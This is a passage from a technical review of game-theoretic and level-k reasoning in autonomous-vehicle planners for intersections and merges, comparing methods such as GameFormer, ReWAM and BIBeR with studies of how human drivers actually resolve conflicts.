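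With four autonomous and four human-driven cars, one of the planner's 40 runs (2.5%) ended in a collision. Its arrival rate was 95%, and its average travel time was 11.9 s. The plain tree search was faster at 10.0 s, but 17.5% of its runs ended in a collision and its arrival rate was 70%. Elsewhere in the thesis, Lin reports the planner's collision rate in this traffic as below 2% in one place and reports no collisions in another. One collision in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%.

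Lin also measured post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one vehicle leaving a conflict area and the next one entering it. The table shows how often PET fell below 2 seconds at different penetration rates (the share of vehicles that are autonomous).

| Penetration rate | PET below 2 s |
|---|---|
| 20–33% | 0–3% |
| 43% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 67–100% | 0% |

The risk is highest when the share of autonomous cars is in the middle of the range. Lin suggests that autonomous cars drive defensively among mostly human drivers, but in more balanced traffic they try to coordinate with each other while also adapting to humans. Some of the shares, such as 67%, are impossible with eight vehicles, so the total number of vehicles probably varied too. Changes in crowding at the intersection could therefore explain part of the pattern.

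The safety distances appear to account for much of the planner's success in mixed traffic. When half the cars were autonomous, PET fell below 2 s in 8.7% of cases with a fixed distance of 2 m, and in 2.8% when the distance was adjusted to the cars' speeds, directions and positions. The plain tree search had neither the adjusted distances nor the levels, so comparing the planner with it does not show what the levels contributed. The simulated humans followed the same formula that the planner used to predict them, which has no term for crossing traffic. A real driver might speed up on noticing that the autonomous car keeps its distance.

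### Separating the order from the level

In a 2025 method from Jilin University, Li and colleagues keep the crossing order separate from the reasoning level. They set the initial levels partly by how strongly the vehicles' predicted trajectories affect each other. Keeping the crossing order separate could help in the test with four left turns, where every vehicle has the same level, if the priority rule can rank vehicles in identical positions.

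The method represents each vehicle as a rectangle to assess the risk of collision. Li and colleagues tested it on crossing paths, a direct conflict and dense traffic, and report that the vehicles passed through safely. Their snapshots and speed curves show how the vehicles resolved particular encounters but not how often the method would fail.

### Leaders and followers

A planner can also dispense with levels and assign roles from the rules of the road. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, do this in a model from the University of Michigan, which they designed mainly for traffic simulators. For each pair of vehicles, they go through four rules until one of them identifies a leader:

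1. If both vehicles are inside the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads.
2. If at least one is still outside, the one closer to the entrance, or already past it, leads.
3. If their distances are too similar to tell apart and they come from adjacent roads, the one on the right leads.
4. If there is still no leader, a vehicle going straight leads one that is turning.

If none of the rules applies, both vehicles act as followers. In the two-car game, where the cars come from adjacent roads at equal distances, the third rule picks the car on the right.

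A follower can't observe the leader's current action in time to respond to it, so it prepares for the worst. Let R_F and R_L be the follower's and leader's rewards when the follower chooses plan f and the leader chooses plan l. They choose as follows:

- The follower picks the plan f* with the largest value of min_l R_F(f, l).
- The leader picks the plan with the largest value of R_L(l, f*).

The follower uses the worst-case level-0 rule from earlier, and the leader plays a best response to it, as a level-1 vehicle would. Two level-1 cars can collide, but the four rules that assign these roles never make both cars in a pair leaders, as long as the drivers judge the distances alike. At worst, both cars are followers and they stall.

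With more than two vehicles, each one considers its interaction with each other vehicle separately. It scores a plan by its worst result across these pairs, then picks the plan with the highest score. A follower can enter the intersection before the leader has cleared it if their plans hardly conflict.

#### Breaking a deadlock

Roles assigned pair by pair can form a loop. If four cars arrive together from four directions, each follows the car on its right and leads the car on its left. No car leads in every pair, so all four may stop.

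Li and colleagues resolve this deadlock by copying what drivers often do. When every vehicle in the conflict has stopped and none plans to move, each edges forward with some probability, unless it would hit a car that stays still. If only one car moves, it is then closer to the intersection, so the second rule makes it the leader. In a simulation with eight identical cars going straight, all eight stopped, one edged forward and crossed, and the others followed in clockwise order.

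The risk is that several cars move at once. Suppose four cars are stuck and each moves with probability 1/4 at every step. The average wait until a car moves is about 1.5 steps, but 38% of the time at least two cars start together. Lowering the probability to 1/20 reduces this to 8% but raises the average wait to 5.4 steps.

Li and colleagues found that simultaneous moves of this kind caused most of the collisions in their larger test. They generated random intersections with three, four or five roads, and ran 100 simulations for each number of roads with two, four, six, eight and ten vehicles. A run succeeded if every vehicle reached its destination within 60 seconds without a collision. At intersections with three or four roads, every run with two or four vehicles succeeded, and the success rate stayed above 90% with up to ten vehicles. The rate fell to 84% with ten vehicles and five roads.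 With six vehicles at a four-way intersection, 3% of runs failed, compared with almost half for an older model in which cars could only stop or go.

These results look better than those Lin and colleagues got with the Stackelberg planner, which is also a leader-follower method. Lin and colleagues blame the planner's rigid roles, which don't suit a symmetric scene. But their planner is based on a different model, built for roundabouts, and they started every vehicle at the same distance, whereas Li and colleagues varied the distances and speeds in the larger test.

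#### Roles against inferred levels

Li and colleagues also compared their model with an adaptive level-k planner, which estimates each driver's level from their actions and has no right-of-way rules. Three cars approached a four-way intersection from the same distance and at the same speed. The blue car came from the south and turned left, the red one came from the east and turned left, and the green one came from the north and went straight. Under the four rules, green should go first, red second and blue last.

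In the first run, blue used roles while red and green used adaptive level-k reasoning. Blue gave way to both, which made them more confident that blue was a cautious level-1 driver. In the second run, blue used adaptive level-k reasoning while red and green used roles. Green went first, as the rules require, and red waited for it. Blue took red's waiting as a sign that red was a cautious driver and went ahead of it. Red had the right of way over blue but waited again, and there was no collision.

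Both models resolved the conflict, but two runs are too few to tell which is safer or faster. The role-based model clearly needs less computation. Its work for each vehicle grows linearly with the number of vehicles, while the adaptive planner considers every combination of levels that the other drivers might have. With three possible levels per driver, that is 27 combinations for four cars and 19,683 for ten. The extra computation comes from uncertainty about the levels, so a level-k planner that set them by rule would avoid it.

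The second run also shows a weakness in treating depth of reasoning as a trait. Blue's planner could attribute red's waiting only to red's level, so it classed a driver who was obeying the rules as timid. A planner that estimated levels but also accounted for right of way could have inferred that red was waiting for green and had no reason to let blue go first.

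## Depth as rounds of prediction inside learned planners

The planners in the previous sections usually give different vehicles different depths or roles. Some neural network planners instead use the same depth for every vehicle. The network predicts how all the vehicles will move, then revises each prediction in light of the others for a fixed number of rounds. The number of rounds is the depth, so the planner doesn't have to infer each driver's depth or decide how to allocate depth among vehicles. The designer picks the depth that performs best in tests.

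Each level responds to the level below, as in the hand-written recursion. But these networks mostly learn their responses from recordings of human driving instead of searching for the plan with the highest reward.

### GameFormer

This approach to driving goes back to *GameFormer* (2023), by Huang, Liu and Lv. It uses transformers, neural networks that learn how strongly each part of their input should influence the others. An encoder turns the map and the vehicles' recent movements into a description of the scene. A series of decoders then makes the predictions:

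- The level-0 decoder predicts several possible futures for each vehicle from the scene alone, with a probability for each.
- The level-k decoder takes the scene and the futures from the level-(k−1) decoder, and predicts a new set of futures for each vehicle.

When the decoder updates its prediction for a vehicle, a mask hides that vehicle's own future from the set of futures the vehicle responds to. But the decoder still starts from its previous prediction for the vehicle and revises it, whereas in strict level-k reasoning a vehicle's level-k plan does not depend on its own level-(k−1) plan.

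Training rewards the network at every level for matching what the human drivers did. From level 1 upwards, it also penalizes futures that come close to another vehicle's possible futures predicted at the level below. Within a safety margin, the penalty at distance d is 1/(d + 1), which is 1 at zero distance and 0.2 at four metres.

Every level is trained to match the same recorded trajectory, so training does not make the levels alternate between going and waiting as they do in the two-car game. Level 0 is a first estimate that later levels improve, rather than a model of a careless driver.

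Huang and colleagues tested different depths on interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings, such as merges and left turns. They measured planning error as the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over five seconds.

| Highest level | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 m | 3.8% |
| 1 | 0.88 m | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.85 m | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.84 m | 2.7% |
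| 4 | 0.83 m | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.82 m | 2.5% |
| 6 | 0.82 m | 2.4% |

They chose level 4 for planning and suggest that this limit reflects how deeply humans reason. But in a second task, predicting the paths of two interacting road users over eight seconds, six levels worked best. They attribute the worse results with eight levels to unstable training and overfitting. Because the limit depends on the task and the training, it is better evidence about the network than about drivers.

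### ReWAM

*ReWAM*, from September 2026, adds levels to a world action model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop and uses this prediction to plan. Earlier models of this kind predicted other vehicles as part of the scene. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and the carmaker Leapmotor wanted to represent them as decision makers. Their planner works as follows:

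1. A video model turns four front-camera images and a navigation instruction into a shared internal representation of the future scene.
2. One action model predicts a four-second trajectory for the autonomous car. A separate action model does this for up to ten other vehicles within 80 m.
3. The planner condenses each trajectory into a compact code and passes these codes to both action models.
4. At the next level, both models update at the same time, so each vehicle responds to the trajectories that the others had one level below.

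ReWAM uses the same two action models at every level, whereas GameFormer has a separate decoder for each level. ReWAM is therefore closer to the strict definition, in which each level applies the same best-response rule to a different prediction.

ReWAM avoids the need to write a reward function by assuming that each recorded trajectory is a best response to the others. If this is true of every driver, the recorded traffic is a Nash equilibrium by definition. ReWAM therefore doesn't compute an equilibrium while driving, but its training assumes that human drivers had already reached one.

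The planner, ReWAM, scored 90.6 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, compared with 89.1 for DriveLaW, the world action model it builds on. The score combines avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort. With one level ReWAM scored 90.03. Second, third and fourth levels raised this to 90.48, 90.55 and 90.64, and a fifth brought no further gain.

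### Responding to others or computing for longer

More rounds can improve a plan even if the planner ignores how other vehicles would respond. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that repeatedly revises candidate trajectories for its own car, using the parts of the camera images around those trajectories in each round. The planner has no reasoning levels and doesn't model other vehicles revising their plans in response. To show that level-k reasoning helps, a test therefore needs a comparison planner that keeps the extra rounds but leaves out those responses.

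Huang and colleagues ran such a test by keeping GameFormer's decoding layers but no longer passing the predicted futures from one level to the next. The last column below shows how much of the improvement over level 0 remained.

| Measure | Level 0 | Four levels | Four levels, no futures passed on | Improvement that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 0.946 m | 0.833 m | 0.921 m | 22% |
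| Collision rate | 3.84% | 1.98% | 2.95% | 48% |
| Error in predicting others | 1.096 m | 0.853 m | 0.924 m | 71% |

Extra layers alone account for most of the improvement in predicting other vehicles and about half of the reduction in collisions, but most of the improvement in the car's own plan depends on the predicted futures. This is good evidence that exchanging predictions matters, although the test may also have removed each vehicle's own previous trajectory. A better control would hide only the other vehicles' trajectories.

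Two further tests complicate the level-k interpretation. When trained without the penalty for coming close to others, the four-level model had a collision rate of 4.17%, slightly worse than level 0, even though it still received the predicted futures. Predicting how others will move did not make the plans safer until training also penalized conflicts. When Huang and colleagues applied a single decoder four times instead of using four separate ones, the collision rate rose to 3.82%. The separate decoders seem to learn different stages of refinement rather than repeat one step of reasoning, though they also give the network more parameters.

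#### What ReWAM's gains measure

The evidence from ReWAM is weaker. About 60% of its gain over DriveLaW already appeared at level 1. Level 1 also introduced the model of other vehicles and information about their current states, which came from the dataset's annotations instead of the cameras. The researchers trained each deeper version further, starting from the level-1 model, so the gains from depth could partly reflect extra training. They did not test extra rounds of prediction without responses.

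They did divide the test scenes by how strongly the vehicles interacted. The third column below weights each gain by the number of scenes in the group. DiffusionDrive is another learned planner.

| Interaction | Gain over DriveLaW | Share of the total gain | Gain over DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 55% | 2.86 |
| Weak | 1.13 | 11% | 1.69 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 6% | 2.77 |
| Strong | 1.93 | 14% | 2.26 |
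| Critical | 4.59 | 14% | 2.54 |

ReWAM's gain over DriveLaW is by far largest in critical scenes, as we would expect if responding to others helped. But these make up less than 5% of the scenes, and more than half of the total gain comes from scenes with no interaction, where there is nobody to respond to. DriveLaW is also unusually weak in critical scenes. ReWAM's gain over DiffusionDrive is slightly larger in scenes without interaction than in critical ones.

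The benchmark cannot test how vehicles respond to each other because, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), its simulation is non-reactive. The planner commits to one trajectory, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. A planner that correctly expects another driver to brake if it edges forward gets no credit unless that driver also braked in the recording.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) show in *Driving on Memory* how little the score depends on current traffic. They removed the camera images from a planner and gave it stored information from earlier drives at the same place, along with the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command. It scored 91.1, higher than ReWAM, without any view of the vehicles around it. It drove more cautiously where traffic was likely. The original planner scored 93.7 with its cameras, so seeing the traffic still helped.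 But a gain of half a point from adding levels is weak evidence of better interaction. Removing the cameras hurt performance much more on two benchmarks where the car's actions affect what happens next.

### Repeated responses over a fixed set of trajectories

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, use rounds of response without a network that generates new trajectories each time. Their planner, BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response), starts with up to 128 candidate trajectories for the autonomous car and five predicted trajectories for each other vehicle. These stay fixed, and each round changes only their weights:

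new weight = old weight × exp(c × R)

Here R is the trajectory's reward given the current weights of the other vehicles' trajectories. A trajectory loses reward if it is likely to cause a collision or come too close to another vehicle. The autonomous car also earns rewards for progress and comfort, but the other vehicles do not. Only their initial predicted probabilities represent their tendency to keep moving, so the updates push them towards getting out of the way.

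The confidence c limits this risk. It is the probability, updated by Bayes' rule, that the revised predictions explain a driver's observed movements better than the original ones. If the revised prediction is that a driver will yield but the driver keeps going, c falls and the planner relies more on its original prediction.

Distelzweig and colleagues describe the result as an approximate Nash equilibrium. In their tests, the weights concentrated on particular trajectories instead of switching back and forth, after an average of 1.3 rounds in stationary traffic and 2.2 in left turns. They measured this convergence but did not prove it, and weights can settle without reaching an equilibrium.

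On one set of everyday scenes, the score rose from 61.9 with no rounds to 89.9 after one and 90.9 after ten. The large first jump is weak evidence that modeling interaction helps, because the first round is also the first time that progress counts. Before that round, all of the car's candidates have equal weight and the planner picks a very slow one.

SPDM is a more useful comparison because it chooses among the same kind of candidates but assumes other vehicles will keep a constant velocity. The scores below are from simulations in which a separate neural network drove the other vehicles and responded to the car.

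| Test scenes | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| Broad validation set | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Random selection | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Difficult selection | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| Lane changes in traffic | 63.4 | 70.0 |

BIBeR did better where the car had to find a gap and slightly worse in everyday driving. The lane-change test has only 30 scenes, and BIBeR also had a more sophisticated prediction model, so the responses may not explain the whole difference. In a test that better isolates the responses, Distelzweig and colleagues kept the models and the number of rounds the same but updated the autonomous car last instead of first. The car then mostly adapted to the others, and performance dropped significantly, so computation alone cannot explain the drop.

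GameFormer scored 38.0 in the same lane-change test, below the 54.1 scored by a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes. Rounds of prediction are therefore not enough to make a planner good at interactive driving.

### Rounds during training

The levels can also shape how vehicles learn, rather than how they plan on the road. *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem in training several agents together. Each agent adjusts its policy to suit the others' current policies, but those policies are about to change too.

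Their method predicts these changes before making them. Let θ_i be the parameters of agent i's policy, J_i its expected reward and η its learning rate. The level-k update is

θ_i(k) = θ_i + η ∇J_i(θ_i, θ_j(k−1) for all other agents j),

where ∇J_i is the direction in which a change to agent i's own parameters raises its reward fastest. Every level starts from the same θ_i, so a higher k does not mean a larger step. It means a step that takes better account of the steps the others are taking.

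Reddi and colleagues prove that the levels converge if the learning rate η is below 1/(L(n − 1)), where n is the number of agents and L limits how strongly the others' parameters affect an agent's gradient. The largest possible change from one level to the next is then multiplied by ηL(n − 1) at each level. With four agents, L = 2 and η = 0.05, this factor is 0.3. These steps are small enough to settle, unlike the full best responses in the two-car game, which alternate forever because each is a complete switch between going and waiting.

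Training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains from a small change to its own policy, if it starts close enough to that equilibrium and further conditions hold. The two-car game has an equilibrium for each order of the cars, so convergence alone does not determine which car goes first. Reddi and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft II battles and on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, but not on driving. In their tests, two levels gave most of the benefit.

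*CHARMS* trains one level-1 driver and eight level-2 drivers on a simulated three-lane highway, each among cars one level below it. Each level-2 driver combines a preference for safety or efficiency with one of four social attitudes, from competitive to altruistic. *CHARMS* then adjusts the drivers' networks to match recorded driving on German highways, while limiting how far they move from their earlier training.

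CHARMS generates traffic by mixing the eight level-2 styles rather than different levels. It uses a Poisson distribution for the social attitudes, as Camerer and colleagues did for the number of reasoning steps, though there is no clear reason why altruism should follow it. All the generated drivers have learned to respond to level-1 cars, but in this traffic they meet other level-2 cars. The same mismatch raised crash rates in Köprülü and Yıldız's merging tests.

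A CHARMS driver tested among 20 rule-based cars had a collision rate of 0.4%, compared with 2.3% for an earlier level-k model that was not trained on human data. Traffic generated by CHARMS also matched the German recordings more closely in speed and following distance. Both results support adding human data to level-k training, but neither shows what the levels contribute. The closer match is partly expected because CHARMS learned from the same set of recordings.

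Training each level's policy separately does not guarantee that it is the best response to the level below. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) studies this problem in pursuit games. A program trained to choose among level-k policies by their rewards often picked a different policy from the one designed for the opponent's true level.

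### Who goes first at equal depth

If two identical cars update their plans at the same time, more rounds of prediction do not stop them from colliding or stalling. Updating one car at a time prevents both outcomes, as in the two-car game when both cars start by planning to go.

| Round | Both update together | A updates, then B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both go | both go |
| 1 | both wait | A waits, B goes |
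| 2 | both go | A waits, B goes |
| 3 | both wait | A waits, B goes |

BIBeR updates the vehicles in turn, always starting with the autonomous car. In the game above, A waits if it updates first, because B starts by going. If both started by waiting, A would go. In BIBeR's tests, updating the autonomous car first generally led the other vehicles to adapt to it.

GameFormer and ReWAM update all the vehicles together, so they have no such order. They have to learn who goes first from the recordings. If drivers usually give way to the car on the right, the network can learn to predict this at every level. GameFormer can also predict more than one outcome. In one scene, it assigned probabilities to a future in which a vehicle accelerated to pass first and another in which it yielded.

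Neither solution guarantees that two autonomous cars will agree. Each car runs its own planner, so two BIBeR cars would each put themselves first in the order and might both expect the other to yield. Two cars that learned the same convention would agree only in situations it covers, and the convention would not help four cars arriving together from four directions. GameFormer, ReWAM and BIBeR were tested with recorded, rule-based or separately trained traffic, not with copies of the same planner. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* calls for tests of whether game-theoretic agents choose realistically among several equilibria, including in unfamiliar conditions.

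A shared order of decisions would remove the ambiguity. In *Beyond Self-Play*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulate nearly 300 vehicles in a Californian road network. The vehicles choose manoeuvres in sequence, each taking account of the choices made before its own, and a neural network then turns the manoeuvres into steering and acceleration. The simulation had 2.4 collisions per 1,000 km, compared with 4.8 when the same kind of network predicted movements without the sequence of decisions. But cars on a real road would first have to agree on the sequence, which is the problem that assigned depths were meant to solve.

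## Do human drivers reason in levels?

The learned planners in the previous section can use rounds of prediction without assuming anything about how people think, but a planner that infers a driver's level relies on the assumption that people reason in levels. If they do not, "probably level 1" may still be a fair summary of a driver's behavior so far, but there is little reason to trust the model's predictions for that driver in a new situation.

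The evidence for level-k driving models, such as that of Tian and colleagues, comes mostly from laboratory experiments. In most of those experiments people play unfamiliar games, whereas drivers have years of practice but only a second or two to decide. A few studies have compared level-k models with real driving.

### A busy intersection in Waterloo

Sarkar and Czarnecki used a drone to film a signalized intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The recording contains 3,649 vehicles, 264 pedestrians, and about 44,000 decision points. Even with traffic lights, drivers have to settle some conflicts themselves. Drivers turning left need a gap in the oncoming traffic, and drivers turning right on red need a gap in the crossing traffic.

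The study sets up a new game every second for each turning vehicle. Drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a trajectory that carries it out. They reason about the other drivers' choices only when picking the manoeuvre. Every model uses the best-case or the worst-case rule to pick the trajectory.

Sarkar and Czarnecki compare two ways of choosing the manoeuvre. The first is quantal level-k, which combines level-k reasoning with the quantal response introduced earlier. If a driver expects the others to do b, the probability of action a is

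P(a) = exp(λu(a, b)) / Σ exp(λu(a′, b)),

where u is the reward and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The precision λ is the rationality coefficient described earlier, so drivers with a higher λ make fewer mistakes. The population mixes two levels:

P(a) = αP₀(a) + (1 − α)P₁(a),

where α is the share of level 0. Level-0 drivers follow the best-case or worst-case rule with some error, and level-1 drivers respond to level-0 drivers whom they assume to make no errors.

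The rival model is equilibrium play with errors. It first finds every Nash equilibrium (a\*, b\*) in which nobody randomizes. The cost of an action is what the driver loses by choosing it instead of the equilibrium action, measured from whichever equilibrium makes the loss smallest:

c(a) = min [u(a\*, b\*) − u(a, b\*)], and P(a) = exp(−λc(a)) / Σ exp(−λc(a′)).

Drivers in this model usually follow an equilibrium strategy, and they make mistakes that lower their payoff slightly more often than mistakes that lower it a lot. They don't need to know how error-prone the other drivers are.

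The table applies both models to the two-car game, with λ = 0.2 for illustration.

| Model | Probability that A goes |
|---|---|
| Level 0 (best-case rule) | 60% |
| Level 1 | 10% |
| Half level 0, half level 1 | 35% |
| Equilibrium with errors | 50% |

The equilibrium model gives 50% because going and waiting each belong to one of the two equilibria, so neither is penalized. If B had a clear lead that removed the equilibrium in which A goes first, without changing A's other payoffs, the equilibrium model would also give 10%, because equilibrium and level-1 drivers would both expect B to go. Recordings can distinguish these two models only where they make different predictions about what the other driver will do.

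#### What fitted best

The 25 models in the study also differ in which of the other drivers' trajectories a driver considers. As described earlier, some models include only one typical trajectory per manoeuvre, and others add the extremes. A third group adds random variations around the typical trajectory.

The equilibrium models that included the extremes fitted best, with the lowest scores on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Sarkar and Czarnecki then fitted each model to 75% of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this 30 times. The equilibrium models again did better than the level-k models, except for the one with a single typical trajectory, which predicted worst of all 25 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore advise using a level-0 or level-1 model when a planner can consider only one trajectory per manoeuvre.

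These results make a good case for equilibrium. Drivers don't have to work out an equilibrium in a second. Crawford and colleagues accept that people can reach equilibrium through long experience with similar games, and most drivers have turned left across traffic thousands of times. Level-k reasoning was designed for people without such experience. Drivers also know from traffic rules which equilibrium to expect. The equilibrium model allows for mistakes, so a driver who occasionally misjudges a gap does not refute it.

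The study's level-k models stop at level 1. Equilibrium with errors outperformed a mixture of levels 0 and 1, but the study did not test a population that included level-2 drivers. In the two-car game, a level-1 and a level-2 car reach an equilibrium together, so a level-k model with higher levels might also fit some of the behaviour that favoured the equilibrium model.

Measuring errors against the nearest equilibrium also favors the equilibrium model, because when there are several equilibria, a driver's action counts as zero error if it matches any of them. The test on unseen data is fairer in this respect, because a model that spreads its probability over several actions gives less to the one the driver took.

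The mixed models estimate a nearly even split between level 0 and level 1. The estimated share is 0.519, which the study's formula defines as the level-0 share but its text describes as the level-1 share. Because the models apply the same mixture to every driver, they would fit equally well whether half of the drivers were at each level or each driver behaved like level 0 half of the time.

How closely drivers matched the models' predictions depended more on the situation than on the choice of model. The match was much closer when drivers were turning right or when the light was amber or red. For drivers who accelerated or braked sharply, a level-0 model was the closest on average. The reward function was fixed in advance, with half of the weight on giving way to pedestrians and a quarter each on progress and distance from other vehicles. Different weights could change the ranking of the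 models.

### A richer level 0

In the follow-up, Sarkar and colleagues used the level-0 driver described earlier, who has a personal safety threshold and follows either an accommodating or a non-accommodating rule. They tested it on 1,678 encounters between a turning vehicle and an oncoming one, from the Waterloo recordings and the German inD dataset. The table shows how often each model matched what the driver did.

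| Model | Waterloo, left turns | Waterloo, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, accommodating | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Level 0, non-accommodating | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Level 1, responding to the richer level 0 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Earlier quantal level-k model, λ = 0.5 | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Equilibrium, any safe enough action | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
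| Equilibrium, same manoeuvre | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |

The richer level 0 made level 1 more realistic in all four sets. But a model counted as matching if any combination of safety thresholds reproduced the driver's choices. The earlier quantal model instead had a fixed λ from another study and had to give those choices a probability of at least one half. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the freedom to vary the thresholds.

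The first equilibrium model, which lets drivers deviate from an equilibrium if the result is still safe enough for them, matched at least as many turns as level 1 in every set. But Sarkar and colleagues consider level 1 more reasonable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the equilibrium model needed average safety thresholds between −0.84 and −0.94, which describe drivers who care very little about safety. Level 1 needed thresholds between −0.4 and 0.51. The objection is reasonable, since a driver with a very low threshold will accept almost anything and so is easy to match. However, it assumes that most drivers have moderate thresholds, which the researchers did not measure.

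The percentages for the two level-0 rules add up to 100% in each column, so together the rules account for every turn in the data. Sarkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules suit human driving. This also makes level 0 hard to disprove, because if a driver can prefer either waiting or proceeding, and can switch between them for reasons the model doesn't specify, almost any sequence of the two is consistent with level 0. The accommodating rule probably does well because drivers turning across oncoming traffic normally have to give way.

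This study stops at level 1 too. Sarkar and colleagues argue that the equilibrium models already cover deeper reasoning, and that higher levels have added little in other fields.

### Recorded highway driving

Albaba and Yildiz trained policies up to level 3 and compared them with recordings of 2,168 drivers on US Highway 101 and 1,835 on Interstate 80, both in California. They did not fit the policies to the recordings, although they used the US-101 data to choose the categories for distances and accelerations. They did not use the I-80 data to build the model, so it provides an independent test.

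They measured agreement separately for each driver:

1. Find every traffic situation that the driver was in at least three times.
2. Count how often the driver took each of seven actions there, such as braking or moving left.
3. Compare these frequencies with the policy's probabilities, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
4. Count the situation as a success unless the test rejects a match at the 5% level.

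A driver's score is the percentage of situations that pass. The table shows the average scores for policies that sort distances and speeds into three groups, for policies that use exact values, and for a policy that picks each of the seven actions with equal probability.

| Data | Minimum visits | Level-k, grouped values | Level-k, exact values | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 | 3 | 40.2% | 76.7% | 34.0% |
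| US-101 | 5 | 34.8% | 72.7% | 20.5% |
| I-80 | 3 | 46.4% | 71.5% | 14.9% |
| I-80 | 5 | 41.9% | 64.5% | 6.3% |

The policies with exact values clearly did better than chance. But passing this test is weak evidence that a policy matches a driver, because three visits are too few to rule out many policies. If a policy gives braking, the most extreme action on the scale, a probability of 40%, a driver following it would brake on all three visits 6.4% of the time, so the test would not reject the policy if the driver did so. This explains how random actions could pass in a third of the US-101 situations. All the scores fell when Albaba and Yildiz required five visits, although the level-k policies kept most of theirs.

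The comparison also doesn't isolate the contribution of the levels. Replacing grouped values with exact ones nearly doubled the score on US-101, without any change to the levels. The only baseline was random driving, which any policy that had learned to avoid collisions and maintain speed would probably beat. A policy trained with the same rewards but without a hierarchy would be a better baseline. The results aren't broken down by level either, so we can't tell from them how many drivers reasoned at level 1, 2 or 3.

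#### Levels between the whole numbers

Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, allow levels such as 0.6 or 1.4. In their example, a level-0 driver turns right with probability 0.8 and a level-1 driver with probability 0.15, so a real driver who turns right with probability 0.4 fits neither level. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical technique for drawing smooth curves through known points, to fill in the policies between whole levels. They tested the method on recorded traffic and report that it can produce more accurate driver models.

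Linear interpolation between the two levels would put the driver in the example at level 0.62, but it is hard to say what 0.62 steps of reasoning would mean. The driver could be switching between levels 0 and 1, or could have a moderate driving style unrelated to depth of reasoning. A scale with more values will usually fit the data better, even if it doesn't measure depth of reasoning.

### Two drivers in one simulator

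Another weakness of recorded traffic is that researchers cannot control the cars' starting positions or speeds. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) instead had nine pairs of people drive live in a shared simulation. Each pair completed 110 merges, in which two lanes joined and the cars would collide if both kept their speed. The drivers saw the road from above and controlled only the accelerator and brake. The researchers told them that neither car had the right of way, and asked them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. After a collision, they had to wait 20 seconds.

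Only 28 of the 990 merges (2.8%) ended in a collision. The starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. The study used ten conditions in which the cars started with different positions or speeds. In five of these, the same side went first every time in all nine pairs, and in a sixth there was one exception. Leaving out a small bias towards the right-hand driver, the fitted model is

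ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.15h − 3.41v,

where p is the probability that a driver merges first. The variable h is how many metres ahead that driver would be at the merge point if both cars kept their speed, and v is how much faster the driver is going, in m/s. At equal speeds, a driver with a 2 m lead goes first 91% of the time. A driver who is 0.8 m/s faster but has no lead goes first only 6% of the time, probably because the faster car usually starts further back and looks as if it is behind.

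Inferring a driver's character from recorded traffic can be misleading. Siebinga and colleagues criticize an earlier study that labelled drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they let it in. Many of those drivers may have done so simply because they were already ahead of or behind the merging car. A planner that infers a driver's level of reasoning could make the same mistake unless its model correctly predicts what drivers at each level would do from those positions.

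Differences between drivers could affect the outcome most when neither car started ahead or faster. If each driver had a fixed depth of reasoning and always chose the best response, each pair should have produced the same result every time. In the fitted model, the left driver's chance of going first instead ranges from 24% to 54% across pairs. The fitting method pulls these estimates towards the average, so the real differences may be larger, but the estimates don't suggest that one driver in each pair was consistently more assertive.

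#### How the pairs agreed

In most merges without a collision, one driver began by accelerating and the other by slowing down. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that, before either driver could act, the two had compatible ideas about who would go first. They call this a shared mental model.

This partly fits the equilibrium view, since each driver was responding well to what the other did. It fits less well with equilibrium models in which drivers randomize independently. *EvoQRE* (2026), a traffic simulation method based on such a model, acknowledges that real traffic often shows implicit coordination, for example in who yields. It contrasts its approach with correlated equilibrium, in which players can base their choices on a shared signal. The starting positions in the simulator could have served as such a signal.

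But the experiment also favoured agreement, because each person met the same partner 110 times, and such repeated experience leads people to equilibrium. Level-k reasoning is more likely to show in the first few encounters between strangers. Siebinga and colleagues suggest pairing drivers at random, which would make such encounters easier to study.

The other main finding is that the drivers picked a steady acceleration, held it until something made them reconsider, and then picked another. They did not keep adjusting their speed to maximize some reward. This suggests that they looked for a plan that was good enough and kept it while it worked. The finding is a problem for both views, and it contradicts planners that model a human as choosing the best action every quarter of a second. A level-k model could allow for it by having drivers reason only at certain moments, but the model would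 then need a theory of what prompts them to think again.

### Why levels are hard to identify

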